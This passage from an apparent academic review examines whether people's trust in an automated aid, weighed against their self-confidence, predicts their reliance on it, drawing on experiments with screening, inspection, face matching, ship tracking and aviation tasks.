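Itoh and colleagues also looked at automation that took safety actions when the person could not intervene. Trust did not decline if the automation was completely reliable, but it tended to decline if the automation was highly reliable and still made occasional errors. The rule cannot predict use here because the operator has no choice to make. This limits the rule's scope but is not evidence against it. The limit is important in emergencies, where designers have the best reasons to let a machine act without the operator's approval.

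### How risk might change the choice

It is tempting to assume that people will do a task themselves when a mistake would be costly. A simple calculation shows why they might not. Let $p_A$ and $p_M$ again be the success rates that a person expects from the machine and from herself. Let $L$ be the loss if the task goes wrong, and let $e$ be whatever else she gains by using the machine, such as saved effort. If she prefers to do the task herself for other reasons, $e$ is negative. She should use the machine when

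$$L\,(p_A - p_M) + e > 0$$

If $e$ is zero, the size of the loss, $L$, makes no difference, because whichever of the person and the automation is more likely to succeed at a trivial task is also more likely to succeed at a dangerous one. If $e$ isn't zero, a larger $L$ gives more weight to the comparison of abilities and less to everything else.

For example, a person might think she is five percentage points more likely to succeed at a task than the machine, while using the machine would save her effort worth 1 point. If a failure loses her 10 points, she should expect using the machine to lose her 0.5 points through extra failures, which is less than the 1 point it saves, so she should use it. If a failure loses her 100 points, the expected loss rises to 5 points, so she should do the task herself. If she thought the machine was better but disliked using it, higher stakes would instead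 push her toward using it.

The calculation helps explain how two predictions by Dzindolet and colleagues that appear to conflict can both be right. They expect larger rewards and penalties to make people work harder and use automation less. Yet they also predict that larger rewards or penalties in the coupon experiments would have made students less likely to reject the superior aid. High stakes should discourage people from delegating out of laziness to a machine they think is worse than themselves, and from rejecting out of pride a machine they know is better. Dzindolet and colleagues had not varied the stakes, so they could not test either prediction, but they do mention interviews in which soldiers from the Gulf War said they had turned off their automated systems.

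The calculation assumes that all failures are equally serious, which is often false. In cancer screening, missing a tumour is usually worse than ordering an unnecessary test. Wiczorek and Meyer (2016), in *Asymmetric effects of false positive and false negative indications on the verification of alerts*, tested how people check a machine's advice in a similar setting. Their 72 students looked for the number 3 in a blurry picture of nine digits, which disappeared after one second. A cueing system indicated whether a 3 was present, and the student could either answer or look at the picture for another three seconds. The students received advice rather than choosing whether to turn automation on or off.

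The experimenters told some students that they were screening for cancer with an alarm system, which gave red and green cues. They told the others that they were sorting two types of tissue with a decision aid, which gave cues in two shades of blue. Students checked more often when they thought they were screening for cancer, although the framing explained only about 6% of the variation that the other factors in the analysis did not. The increase was larger for cues indicating that no target was present. Students whose system was prone to false alarms checked much more under the cancer framing, but the framing made no noticeable difference for students using the other two systems.

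In both groups, a correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and a second look lost 2. A second look therefore improved the expected score only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points, whatever the picture was supposed to represent. Students who cared only about their score had no reason to check more in the cancer condition. The story alone seems to have changed how much students wanted to avoid a miss.

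This supports Riley's claim that risk matters, with some reservations. The two groups saw different colours and labels as well as different stories, so risk may not explain the whole difference between them. With two framings and three systems, an even split would put only 12 students in each combination. Wiczorek and Meyer also reported no ratings of trust or self-confidence, so the cancer story may have made students less trusting, or it may have made them check a system they trusted just as much. They studied trust and self-confidence in a later experiment, *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* (2019).

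Günzler and Manzey, in *Asymmetries in Human Tolerance of Uncertainty in Interaction with Alarm Systems*, note evidence that people accept a little uncertainty when they follow an alarm but not when they contradict it. An operator who is 90% sure that an alarm is real may act without checking, yet check when she is 90% sure that an alarm is false. One rating of trust and one of self-confidence would not predict that difference, because it depends on which mistake she risks making.

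Chancey and Handley (2016), in *Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm*, examined more directly whether these effects work through trust. In their study, 88 people flew a simulated aircraft while a signalling system helped with a second task. The system was 90% reliable at one point and 60% at another. Its errors were mostly false alarms for some people and mostly misses for others. Half the participants were in a high-risk group and half in a low-risk group, according to Chancey's dissertation, *The Effects of Alarm System Errors on Dependence* (2016).

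Participants rated their trust in how well the system performed, how it worked, and what it was for. The researchers then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of one variable's effect on another passes through a third. For example, if false alarms reduce trust, and lower trust makes people respond less to alarms, trust mediates at least part of the effect of false alarms on responses.

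People who experienced more false alarms responded less to alarms, and trust mediated that effect. But when the researchers analysed the different sides of trust separately, they found this path only in the high-risk group. Misses changed how people behaved while the system was silent, but the evidence was against trust mediating this effect. People may have learned to look for themselves when the system was silent, without changing their general opinion of it.

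The high-risk result fits the idea that people give trust more weight when risk is higher. A person may respond to an alarm because it is convenient, or ignore it because she is busy, when little depends on the outcome, but her opinion of the system has more influence when the stakes are higher. Evidence is mixed for the separate, simpler idea that danger makes people less trusting. Satterfield, in *The Influence of Risk on Trust in Automation*, found in two studies that failures during training reduced trust, but did not consistently find that higher risk did.

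So risk probably has more effect on how much trust matters than on trust itself. I would not put great weight on the difference between Chancey and Handley's groups, though, because an effect can be detectable in one group of 44 people and not in another of the same size without being much larger in the first. Their mediation analysis also covered only trust, so we can't tell from it whether risk changes the weight of self-confidence in the same way.

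### Whether the two ratings can absorb the other factors

A defender of the rule can accept most of Riley's diagram and argue that its factors work by changing trust or self-confidence. Dzindolet and colleagues make a version of this argument, proposing that people compare the machine's perceived reliability with their own, and that making a machine more reliable will increase use only if people come to see it as better than themselves. Someone who expects to be right 95% of the time has no reason to switch to an aid whose accuracy improves from 60% to 90%.

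The rule could explain why accuracy changed use in some experiments and not in others. But it can fit either result if researchers infer from use alone whether people came to think the machine was better than they were. The explanation is informative only if researchers measure what people think of the machine and of themselves, and then check that use changes when the rule predicts it should.

Drzakowski (2005) measured several of the competing factors together. In her simulation of airport security, 253 undergraduates searched X-ray images of luggage for guns and knives and could choose to use an automatic screener. Their trust in the screener and their feelings about it both predicted whether they used it. Their desire to reduce mental effort, conscientiousness and extraversion did not. This suggests that some plausible influences on use add little once researchers have measured people's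 attitudes to the machine.

The same study raises doubts about the self-confidence half of the rule, because self-efficacy did not predict use either, and it did not change the effect of trust. This doesn't refute the rule, since self-efficacy is not the momentary self-confidence that the rule concerns. But explaining Riley's other factors through ratings of trust and self-confidence requires both ratings to matter, and in this study only trust clearly did.

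Some influences are also difficult to fit into either rating. A student who thinks it fairer to be paid for her own work is not judging whether she or the automation is more accurate. Dzindolet and colleagues accept this, and their framework includes moral obligation, feelings of control, fatigue and boredom alongside the comparison of abilities. Risk is harder to place because, in the simple calculation, it changes how much the comparison matters without changing either rating.

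An extension of the coupon experiment could test this. The experimenters would ask students to forecast their own accuracy and the aid's, then offer some of them 50 cents for each correct decision and others $50. If students with the same forecasts chose the aid more often when offered $50, the stakes would be affecting their choice in a way that neither trust nor self-confidence can explain.

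## The case that people blend advice with their own judgement

It is easiest to see people settle between a machine's advice and their own view when the answer is a quantity. In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) showed 400 South Korean employees an AI system's suggestion for dividing up a pension balance. The 81% who then revised their portfolios made about half of the suggested change.

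An inspector who must either pass or reject a part has no middle option, but she can let the advice change how much evidence of her own she needs to reject it. Suppose she normally rejects any part longer than 10 centimetres. After a warning she might reject parts longer than 9, and after an all-clear she might pass parts up to 11. Her cutoff would stay at 10 if she ignored the aid, and she wouldn't need to look at the part if she always obeyed it.

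### Inspecting products with a better or a worse aid

The main evidence that the rule misdescribes such situations comes from a 2019 experiment by Wiczorek and Meyer, in which 80 students at Tel Aviv University acted as quality inspectors. Each product was shown as a picture of vertical bars. Faulty and intact products differed in average bar length, but the ranges overlapped, so some products were hard to classify. Half the products were faulty. One second after the picture appeared, an aid displayed a red cue ("Sort out") or a green one ("Pass"), and the student made the final decision. Students gained ten points for a correct decision and lost ten for a wrong one, and each point was a ticket in a cash lottery.

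The researchers measured skill with d′ ("d-prime"), the distance between the averages of the two overlapping distributions in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0, an inspector can't tell faulty products from intact ones. A higher d′ means she separates them better, whether she tends to reject many products or few. Students averaged about 1.79 when they worked alone. One aid was better than the students, with a d′ of 2.6, and the other was worse, with a d′ of 1.05. An inspector who makes both kinds of error equally often would judge 81% of products correctly at the students' d′, 90% at the better aid's and 70% at the worse aid's.

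Wiczorek and Meyer divided the students into four groups of 20. Two groups used the better aid and two used the worse one. In each pair, one group learned after every decision whether the decision was right, although everyone received feedback during training. After a training session, students inspected 60 products alone and rated their confidence in their decisions from 1 to 5. They then practised with the aid on 80 products, rated their trust in it on a similar scale, and inspected another 200 products with its help.

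The students' average self-confidence was 3.48. Their trust in the better aid was about the same, at 3.35, although that aid was clearly more accurate than they were. Their trust in the worse aid was 2.53. Under the trust versus self-confidence rule, students with the worse aid should have ignored it and performed as well as they had alone.

Students with the worse aid followed it to some extent anyway, and their d′ fell to about 1.6 with or without feedback. Students with the better aid used it too little. Without feedback they reached a d′ of 2.0, not significantly better than working alone. With feedback they reached 2.48, still less than they would have scored by always following the aid. Because everyone worked alone first, tiredness could explain some of the decline among students with the worse aid, but the study had no group that did the second half unaided to show how much.

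The ratings did not predict individual behaviour as the rule requires either. Students who trusted their aid more were more willing to accept an all-clear (r = 0.31), but not more willing to obey an alarm. Self-confidence was not related to either response. The correlation with trust may be weak evidence about individuals, because it combines students who had different aids. Students trusted the better aid more and relied on it more, which could produce a correlation even if trust made no difference among students with the same aid.

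Feedback made students follow both red and green cues more, but it had no significant effect on their trust. Students were also more self-confident with feedback. Under the rule, that should have reduced their use of the aid. However, they gave that second confidence rating after working with the aid, so they may have been rating the decisions they made together with it.

### Why a worse adviser can still be worth hearing

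Wiczorek and Meyer thought that students with the worse aid should have ignored it. That is right if the aid makes its mistakes on the same products as the student, but if its mistakes are independent of hers, she can do better by giving it a little weight.

Let $x$ be how long the bars look, measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two averages. Without an aid, a student who thinks faulty and intact products equally likely should reject a product when $x$ is above 0. An aid that is right with probability $a$ changes the odds that the product is faulty by a factor of $a/(1-a)$ when it shows red. She should then reject the product when

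$$x > -\frac{1}{d'}\,\ln\frac{a}{1-a}$$

where $d'$ is her own sensitivity. After a green cue, her cutoff should move equally far in the other direction. For a student with a d′ of 1.79, the ideal shift is 1.23 standard deviations with the better aid and 0.47 with the worse one. The table compares the accuracy she could reach this way with what the students achieved, converting each d′ to a percentage on the assumption that both kinds of error were equally common.

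| | Aid alone | Student alone | Ideal blend | Students with aid, no feedback | Students with aid, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better aid | 90% | 81% | 92% | 84% | 89% |
| Worse aid | 70% | 81% | 84% | 79% | 79% |

The direction version of the rule holds in this calculation, because the ideal shift toward the aid's advice grows as the aid gets better and shrinks as the student gets better. But the shift does not jump when the two are equally good, so someone who blends well has no reason to follow the switching-point version. The difference version is only an approximation, because the formula divides by the student's ability instead of subtracting it.

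The students were therefore not wrong to use the worse aid, but they used it so badly that they would have done better without it.

### Teamwork or overconfidence

Wiczorek and Meyer suggest that students treated the task as teamwork with no clear division of responsibility. A student given an aid might feel she ought to use it a little, even if it is poor. She might also feel that the job is still hers, and so keep contributing when the aid is better than she is. This would explain why students overused the worse aid and underused the better one. Neither general overconfidence nor general distrust would explain both.

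Much of the idea comes from Harvey and Fischer's *Taking Advice* (1997). They gave people different amounts of training on a judgement task and then offered them advice. Even experienced judges took some advice from novices, apparently because they were reluctant to reject help completely. Wiczorek and Meyer put the amount at about 20%, and note that even novices took no more than 40% of the advice they received. People also took more advice from advisers more experienced than themselves, and the amount depended on the difference in experience. Experienced judges took about twice as much advice on the most important judgements, which Harvey and Fischer interpreted as sharing responsibility.

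The effect of relative experience is close to what the difference version of the rule predicts, except that the difference determines how much advice people take, not whether they take any. So in Harvey and Fischer's results, people still compare the adviser with themselves, but they are also reluctant to refuse help and want to share the blame.

Teamwork is a plausible but untested explanation of the inspection results. Wiczorek and Meyer proposed it after seeing the data and did not ask students how they understood their role. They also used it to explain opposite results. Harvey and Fischer's judges relied more on advice when judgements were important, while students in the earlier cancer-screening experiment checked more for themselves. The explanation therefore needs a way to predict whether people will rely more or less on advice. One test would be to tell some inspectors that they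 are responsible for the outcome and others that the aid is, while keeping the aid's accuracy the same.

Overconfidence remains a serious alternative explanation. In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019), Douer and Meyer gave 60 students a similar inspection task, which was hard for half of them (d′ of 1) and easier for the rest (2.3). Each student worked with a poor aid (d′ of 1) and a good one (2.3). Students with the hard task reached a d′ of only 2.0 with the good aid, so they too would have done better by copying it. Douer and Meyer concluded that these students overestimated their own ability compared with the aid's.

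Their ratings only partly support this. On a seven-point scale, students with the hard task rated their own ability at 4.5 on average, while students as a whole rated the good aid at 5.4. They seem either to have known the aid was better but not how much better, or to have known how much better and still wanted to contribute. Under the switching-point version, they should have left the decision to the aid even if they thought it was only slightly better.

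Students with the easier task handled the poor aid much better than Wiczorek and Meyer's students handled theirs. On average, they set their cutoffs for red and green cues 0.7 standard deviations apart, the same distance an ideal user would have chosen. A reluctance to refuse help evidently doesn't always lead people to give a weak adviser too much weight.

Even if people treat an aid as a teammate, they don't treat it as they would a human one. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, studied an aid that gave a yes/no judgement and an estimate of its certainty. People combined its judgements with their own much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs, although the aid was fairly sensitive (d′ = 3).

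### Blending or taking turns

An average can make two different strategies look alike. One inspector might shift her cutoff a little on every product in response to the aid, while another might copy the aid on some products and ignore it on the rest. Both would appear to give the aid partial weight, but the second would be choosing between the aid and her own judgement each time, much as the rule predicts.

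Copying explains the drop in accuracy with Wiczorek and Meyer's worse aid more easily than a shift in the student's cutoff does. If the aid's errors were independent of hers, she would have to shift her cutoff nearly three times as far as the ideal for her accuracy to fall to 79%. It would also fall to 79% if she copied the aid on about a quarter of products and judged the rest unaided.

*Identifying inefficient strategies in automation-aided signal detection* (Tikhomirov, Bartlett and colleagues, 2023) compared the strategies directly. Participants read noisy numbers and decided whether a signal was present, with advice from an aid. The researchers fitted one model in which people always shift their cutoff, another in which they defer completely on some trials, and a third in which they choose at random between these strategies on each trial. The third model fitted best, so the claim that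 people blend advice with their own judgement is only partly right. Because that model treats the choice of strategy as random, it doesn't explain why someone defers on a particular trial.

How people use advice may depend partly on the quality of the aid. Loft and colleagues (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, had people use an aid that was either 75% or 95% reliable to look for conflicts between aircraft. They modelled each decision as a build-up of evidence that ends when there is enough for one answer. People mostly treated the less reliable aid as an adviser. With the more reliable aid, the advice itself fed directly into the build-up, which gave the aid a more independent influence on the decision. The size of that direct influence varied from person to person and correlated with trust. This gives trust a role even where people can't switch the aid off, but the correlation doesn't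 involve self-confidence.

However, people rely too little on good aids. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, aids that were 85% or 96% reliable improved performance, while a 60% reliable aid did not. People still came closest to the best possible use of advice with the 60% aid, because an aid that poor should be almost ignored. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) reports that its 127 participants also consistently fell short of the best possible aided performance. Underuse of good aids is better established than overuse of poor ones, because the evidence for overuse depends more on Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment.

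### Evidence for the rule from matching faces

These results don't rule out a comparison between trust and self-confidence. Lee and Moray proposed the rule for on/off choices, and following a cue is not an on/off choice. Wiczorek and Meyer also measured trust and self-confidence with only one five-point question each, and their participants were students with no professional experience of inspection. If the true correlation between self-confidence and reliance were −0.17, a sample of 80 would detect it only about a third of the time.

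Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024), in *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, found a correlation of that size in an advice situation with twice as many people. Their 160 participants judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person, first alone and then with the answers of a simulated face recognition system. The researchers told them the system was 95% accurate. Between the two stages, participants rated their self-confidence and their trust in the system from 0 to 10.

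Carragher and colleagues measured each person's gain in accuracy as a share of the improvement still possible for them, so that good performers would not seem to ignore the system just because they had few errors to correct. This gain correlated with trust at 0.18, with self-confidence at −0.17, and with trust minus self-confidence at 0.32. This is better evidence for the difference version than Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment is against it, because the sample was larger and everyone used an equally accurate system. The study measured accuracy, not reliance, but with a system this good, people who followed it more would generally gain more.

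Subtraction probably helped because people who rated the system highly also tended to rate themselves highly (r = 0.29). Some people use the top of a scale more than others. Subtracting one rating from the other removes part of that habit's effect, so the difference better reflects how people compared the system with themselves.

The switching-point version of the rule fits the results poorly even here. Participants rated their trust an average of 1.6 points above their self-confidence, but their accuracy was 91.3%, below the 95% they would have achieved by accepting every answer. The 30 people who said they did not trust the system still improved by a median of 6.25 percentage points, compared with 10 points for those who trusted it.

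Participants' forecasts fit even less well with the idea that people simply choose the better performer. Before the second stage, 79% expected to score below 95% with the system's help, although they knew how accurate it was. Only 7.5% thought that their involvement would improve on its accuracy. Many may not have realised that they could copy every answer, and they earned the same amount whatever their score. But the forecasts also fit Wiczorek and Meyer's idea that people feel they should contribute even when doing so doesn't help.

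### When reliability changes and trust does not

In these experiments each aid's accuracy stayed the same. *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* (Holland, Perry and Neyedli, 2024) describes an experiment in which Rittenberg and colleagues (2024) changed it during the task. People judged whether images were mostly blue or mostly orange, and over 300 trials their aid either improved from 50% to 100% reliability or declined from 100% to 50%. Trust fell in both groups, even though performance rose and fell with the aid's reliability. In a second experiment by Rittenberg and colleagues, trust did rise when the aid began at 70%, so trust may be hard to recover after a very poor start.

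Trust followed the aid's reliability more closely among people with more self-confidence, an effect that the rule doesn't include. Perhaps people who are sure of their own answers feel able to use them to check the aid's. Self-confidence would then affect trust as well as compete with it, since a confident person might come to trust a good aid more and a bad aid less. Taking the difference between the trust and self-confidence ratings would miss this effect.

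Holland and colleagues repeated the task with 80 people and measured reliance directly. Participants answered, saw the aid's recommendation, and could then change their answer. When the recommendation differed from their answer, they became more likely to switch to it as the aid improved and less likely as the aid declined. These shifts were small, and participants' trust and self-confidence hardly changed.

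This looks like reliance changing while trust and self-confidence stay the same, but a general rating may miss how sure a person is of a particular answer. An accurate aid disagrees with her mostly when she is wrong, and on many of those trials she was probably guessing. She could defer to it more often without trusting it more, because she was less sure of those answers. The rule might still hold if it compared her confidence in each answer with her trust in each recommendation.

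Participants in that experiment did not learn whether their answers were right, which could explain why their ratings did not change. Holland and Neyedli therefore told another 80 people the correct answer after every trial (*The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, 2025). People who started with the reliable aid trusted it more throughout, but neither trust nor self-confidence changed as the aid got better or worse. Performance again rose and fell with the aid's reliability. Holland and Neyedli suspect complacency, especially among those whose aid had started well. Their performance data don't show that people changed how much they relied on the aid, because someone who copied it on half the trials throughout would also get more answers right as it improved.

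## Whether a harder task changes the choice

When an aid is always present, people tend to follow it more as their task gets harder, as an ideal user of advice would if the aid stayed equally good. Patton cites four studies with this result, published between 2004 and 2011, and two that suggest the opposite. In another experiment she reviews, people under a heavier load agreed more with the aid's alerts but less with its all-clears.

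Early experiments on whether people turn automation on or off, including Riley's, found no effect of task difficulty. In *Performance, Workload, And Fatigue Changes Associated with Automation*, Harris, Hancock and colleagues (1995) had people track a target while managing resources and monitoring several displays, and in some periods let them choose between automatic and manual tracking. According to Patton, the difficulty of the task made no difference to how much they used the automation, but only 10 people took part. An experiment that small would probably detect only a very large effect.

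Harris and colleagues found that participants with seven hours of training switched between manual and automatic tracking when they could, and performed better in those periods than when they were limited to either one. People who switched at random would be unlikely to do that well. The participants may have been responding to moment-to-moment changes in demand, which a comparison of easy and hard conditions would not detect.

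If workload affects people who receive advice but not people who choose whether to switch a machine on, the trust versus self-confidence rule could explain why. Load may change on/off choices only when it changes people's confidence in themselves or their trust in the machine. To test this, researchers would need to specify what has become harder.

### Three ways for work to get harder

Patton describes workload as the mental resources a job requires relative to those a person has available. Researchers can't observe that ratio directly, so they vary the task load, ask people about their perceived workload, or look at performance. Performance is a sign of strain only once people run out of spare capacity. Until then, someone may do as well on a moderately hard task as on an easy one by trying harder.

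These measures can give different results. Patton cites an experiment by Horrey and colleagues in which drivers performed significantly worse when they had a second task, yet rated driving as no more difficult with the task than without it.

The load can also come from something other than the automated task. A driver steering along a motorway does much the same job in fog and heavy traffic as on a clear day, but has less attention to spare for it. Morrison (1993), in *The Adaptive Function Allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program*, a US Navy report, describes how hard it is to separate the effects of one task's load. When the researchers made a tracking task more demanding, people's tracking did not change significantly, but they got better at a classification task they were doing at the same time. They had apparently changed how they tracked. Morrison concluded that several simultaneous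 tasks are best treated as one complex task.

Under the rule, a heavier load on the automated task should increase use if it makes people less sure of themselves and the machine still seems to work well. A heavier load on a second task should have the same effect only if people realize that it is hurting their work on the first. The students in Patton's warehouse experiment apparently didn't realize this, since their confidence with the trucks and their use of the alert stayed about the same when the barcodes were harder.

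### Finding a hostile ship

In her second experiment, Patton made the automated task harder. Fifty people recruited online each steered a ship around a screen that also held 5, 10, 15 or 20 computer-controlled ships. One of these was hostile and either hunted the participant's ship by closing in on it or shadowed it by copying its moves. The others followed rectangular patrols or headed for the participant's starting point. After 6 to 35 moves, the participant had to identify the hostile ship and say whether it was hunting or shadowing.

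A machine-learning aid outlined suspicious ships in yellow, or in red if it calculated a probability of at least 75%. Like the warehouse alert, it provided advice that people could turn on or off, and they still gave the final answer. Participants did 16 trials by hand and 16 with the aid. In the last eight trials, the aid was off unless they switched it on.

The extra ships made the task much harder. Without the aid, participants were right on 36% of trials with 5 ships and 16% with 20. The table shows how their accuracy and use of the aid changed.

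| Ships | Accuracy without aid | Accuracy with aid | Choice trials with aid on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36% | 54% | 52% |
| 10 | 28% | 39% | 55% |
| 15 | 26% | 43% | 59% |
| 20 | 16% | 35% | 63% |

Patton's overall test found no significant difference in use between the four loads (p = 0.13), but a direct comparison of 5 and 20 ships did (p = 0.03). Comparing the extremes after a non-significant overall test is usually a poor way to find an effect, but here the overall test was poorly suited to the obvious prediction, that use rises with load, because it checks for any pattern of differences among the four averages. The averages do rise, in nearly equal steps, and a test for a steady rise, reconstructed from Patton's figures, gives a p-value of about 0.02. Load therefore probably did affect use, but only by 11 percentage points when the number of ships quadrupled.

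It is less clear why people used the aid more at the higher load. The aid improved accuracy by 18 percentage points with 5 ships and 19 with 20, so its benefit gave them almost no more reason to use it. The aid also got worse as ships were added. By the end of a trial, it had highlighted the hostile ship (sometimes along with others) 89% of the time with 5 ships and 62% with 20. The rule predicts that a person who noticed her own decline but not the aid's would switch it on more often. But participants rated their trust and self-confidence only once, at the end, so Patton could not check whether either rating changed with load.

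Those ratings were weakly related to use. The correlation was 0.25 for trust and 0.27 for trust minus self-confidence. Neither was significant (p = 0.08 and 0.06), although an appendix to the thesis marks both as significant. Self-confidence alone had a correlation of −0.08, so subtracting it from trust barely changed the correlation. This is weak evidence against the difference version, because even if the true correlation were 0.27, an experiment with 50 people would have about a 50% chance of producing a non-significant result.

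People also did not seem to choose according to their results. Participants who were bad at finding the ship unaided were no more likely to use the aid (r = 0.007), and those whom it had helped most were only slightly more likely to (r = 0.20). They learned after each trial whether their answer was right, but not which ship was hostile or whether the aid had been wrong, so they may not have known how much it helped. Telling them how much it helped might not have been enough. In *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes* (Patton, Clegg and colleagues, 2025), people first had to use a similar aid heavily and gather plenty of evidence about the ships. Once they were free to choose, they used the aid less than the training had required, though they still did better than they had without it.

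### Two, fifteen and twenty-eight ships

In her third experiment, Patton tried to change how hard the task seemed without changing how hard it was. She cites a study by Schwark and colleagues in which an aid was always present, and people agreed with it more when they had been told that a trial would be difficult, whatever its real difficulty. Patton instead showed one group 2 ships and then 15, and the other group 28 and then 15. She expected 15 ships to look hard after 2 and easy after 28.

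She had 86 participants after excluding four who seemed to have made little effort. The contrast did not work, because the two groups rated 15 ships about equally difficult without the aid (3.97 and 4.15 out of 5). They also switched the aid on about equally often in their first free choices with 15 ships (73% and 80%, not a significant difference). The experiment therefore can't show whether perceived difficulty affects use when task load stays the same.

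It did provide a much wider range of task loads than the second experiment, with ratings of trust and self-confidence at each one.

| | 2 ships | 15 ships | 28 ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice trials with aid on | 45% | 78% | 83% |
| Perceived difficulty (1–5) | 2.37 | 4.06 | 4.29 |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.20 | 3.28 | 3.49 |
| Self-confidence (1–5) | 3.31 | 2.37 | 2.17 |
| Trust minus self-confidence | −0.11 | about 1 | 1.18 |

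Automation use rose by 33 percentage points between 2 and 15 ships, and then by only 5, which was not significant. The gap between trust and self-confidence changed in the same pattern. Nearly all of that change came from self-confidence, which fell by more than a point from 2 ships to 28, while trust rose by 0.29.

*Navigating Task Delegation in Human-Automation Teams* (2025) offers one reason why load might have this effect. It draws on the finding that people tend to think they are better than average at easy tasks and worse than average at hard ones. If they compare themselves with a machine as they do with other people, a harder task will make the machine look better by comparison, even if it has not improved.

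At first sight, these averages are the best support so far for the switching-point version of the rule. With 2 ships, people trusted the aid about as much as they trusted themselves and used it a little under half the time. With more ships, they trusted it more than themselves and used it on most trials.

The individual ratings don't support this. With 2 ships, people who rated the aid above themselves were hardly more likely to use it than people who rated themselves above the aid. Patton gives the correlation between the rating gap and use as 0.05 in a table and 0.12 in the text. The 0.12 is probably right, because it matches both the p-value she reports (0.45) and the separate correlations for trust and self-confidence. If everyone had used the aid when they rated it above themselves, and only then, the correlation would have been around 0.8.

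The difference score failed in the easy condition because trust and self-confidence both correlated negatively with use, so subtracting one from the other mostly cancelled the two correlations. People with more self-confidence used the aid less (r = −0.30), as the rule predicts. But people with more trust also tended to use it less (r = −0.21), which goes against even the direction version. With 41 people, the trust correlation could easily be chance. With 28 ships, trust was positively related to use (r = 0.31), and self-confidence was hardly related to it (r = −0.09).

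One possible reason is that when a task is easy, people decide mainly by how confident they are in their own ability. People who are sure they can watch two ships have no need to think about the aid. With 28 ships, almost everyone doubts their own ability, so the choice depends more on whether they trust the aid. The samples are too small to put much faith in this explanation, and Patton did not test whether the correlations differed significantly between loads.

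Across all loads, the correlation with use was 0.32 for the difference score, −0.28 for self-confidence and 0.12 for trust. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) found a similarly low average correlation for trust across studies. The difference score accounted for only 10% of the variation in use, slightly more than the 8% for self-confidence alone.

### Separating load from self-confidence

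Self-confidence fell as ships were added, so either the lower self-confidence or the additional ships could have caused the rise in use. Patton tried to separate the two effects with logistic regression, which estimates how each factor changes the odds of a yes/no choice while the others stay fixed.

Her first model predicted use from the four ratings: trust, self-confidence, perceived workload and perceived difficulty. Higher self-confidence predicted less use (p < 0.001) and higher trust predicted more use (p = 0.03). Perceived workload and perceived difficulty did not significantly predict use. When she added the number of ships to the model, both that number (p = 0.004) and self-confidence (p = 0.002) predicted use, but trust no longer did.

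Trust may have lost significance when load entered the model because people trusted the aid a little more when there were more ships, so that part of the apparent effect of trust was really an effect of load. This does not show that trust has no effect, because the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest one.

A smaller model, with only self-confidence and load, allows a rough estimate of how much each contributed. If $p$ is the probability of switching the aid on, $S$ is self-confidence and $N$ is the number of ships, Patton's estimates give

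$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = c - 0.36\,S + 0.06\,N$$

where $c$ is a constant. Suppose, as seems likely, that she entered self-confidence on its original five-point scale. Starting from 45% use with 2 ships, the observed fall in self-confidence would by itself raise use to about 53%. The 13 extra ships would by themselves raise it to about 64%. Together they would raise it to about 71%, somewhat short of the 78% that Patton observed. On these figures, less than a third of the effect of load passed through self-confidence.

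The true share could well be larger. The 0.36 comes largely from comparing different people, and differences in how they use the rating scale make self-confidence look less important than it is. Looking at how the same person's rating changes as the task gets harder avoids this problem. The average changes in use closely match those in self-confidence, since most of the rise in use and most of the fall in self-confidence occurred between 2 and 15 ships. The equation assumes that going from 15 to 28 ships has the same direct effect as going from 2 to 15, which is hard to reconcile with the data.

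Two features of the experiment weaken the regression results. Participants gave their ratings after choosing, so some may have felt less confident because they had just relied on the aid. Each person also contributed several blocks of trials, and Patton doesn't mention adjusting for this. If she didn't, the p-values are too small.

Patton concludes that perceived workload influenced use of the aid, because average ratings of workload and difficulty rose along with use when ships were added. But any measure that rises with the number of ships would show the same pattern. Patton's data don't show that individuals who found the task harder used the aid more. The correlation between perceived difficulty and use was near zero (−0.009), and neither rating predicted use in the regressions. People may misjudge a task's difficulty, and *Perceptions of Difficulty in an Automation-Supported Task* (2025)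 notes earlier suggestions that such misjudgements lead to poor choices about automation.

### Aviators with four tasks at once

People in both ship experiments had only one task. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, a report from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) studied 17 military aviators who had four tasks on one screen: monitoring a system, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. They did these in four trials of about five minutes. They could hand any task to automation whenever they liked, and the screen also prompted them to do so when their performance dropped.

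Unprompted handovers depended most on the subtask. Aviators handed over resource management in 87% of trials and tracking in 75%, but communications in 37% and system monitoring in 35%. The researchers measured trust as a general tendency before the trials and as trust in this system after each one. Neither measure predicted how long aviators used the automation. Trust also did not predict handovers or responses to prompts.

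Ranes and colleagues did not measure self-confidence, so their experiment could not test the rule, even though the result looks bad for it. The aviators may have handed over resource management because they thought they were worse at it than at answering the radio, as the rule would predict. They also rated their trust in the automation only as a whole, so they could not report trusting it with tracking but not with communications. And a sample of 17 people is too small to rule out even a fairly strong link with trust, since it would miss a correlation of 0.5 nearly half the time.

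People may have other reasons for preferring to hand over tracking and resource management. Both tasks need continual attention, whereas a radio call needs a response only when it comes. Morrison recommended automating the harder or less rewarding cockpit tasks because pilots tend to keep the easier or more rewarding ones. A pilot who does this may hand over a task she is good at so that she can attend to the others.

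The report's two "task load" conditions presented easy and hard periods in different orders. Automation use did not differ between the conditions, but that doesn't show whether the aviators used more automation during the hard periods.

Aviators did accept prompts more often when they rated their workload higher (an average of 20.8 when they accepted, against 15.9 when they didn't). This may help explain why the early on/off studies found no effect. A heavy load makes help more valuable, but it also leaves less attention for deciding whether to switch an aid on. When people are prompted, or the aid is always present, they don't have to think of using it themselves. Harris and colleagues' trained participants may have switched freely because practice had similarly made switching easier.

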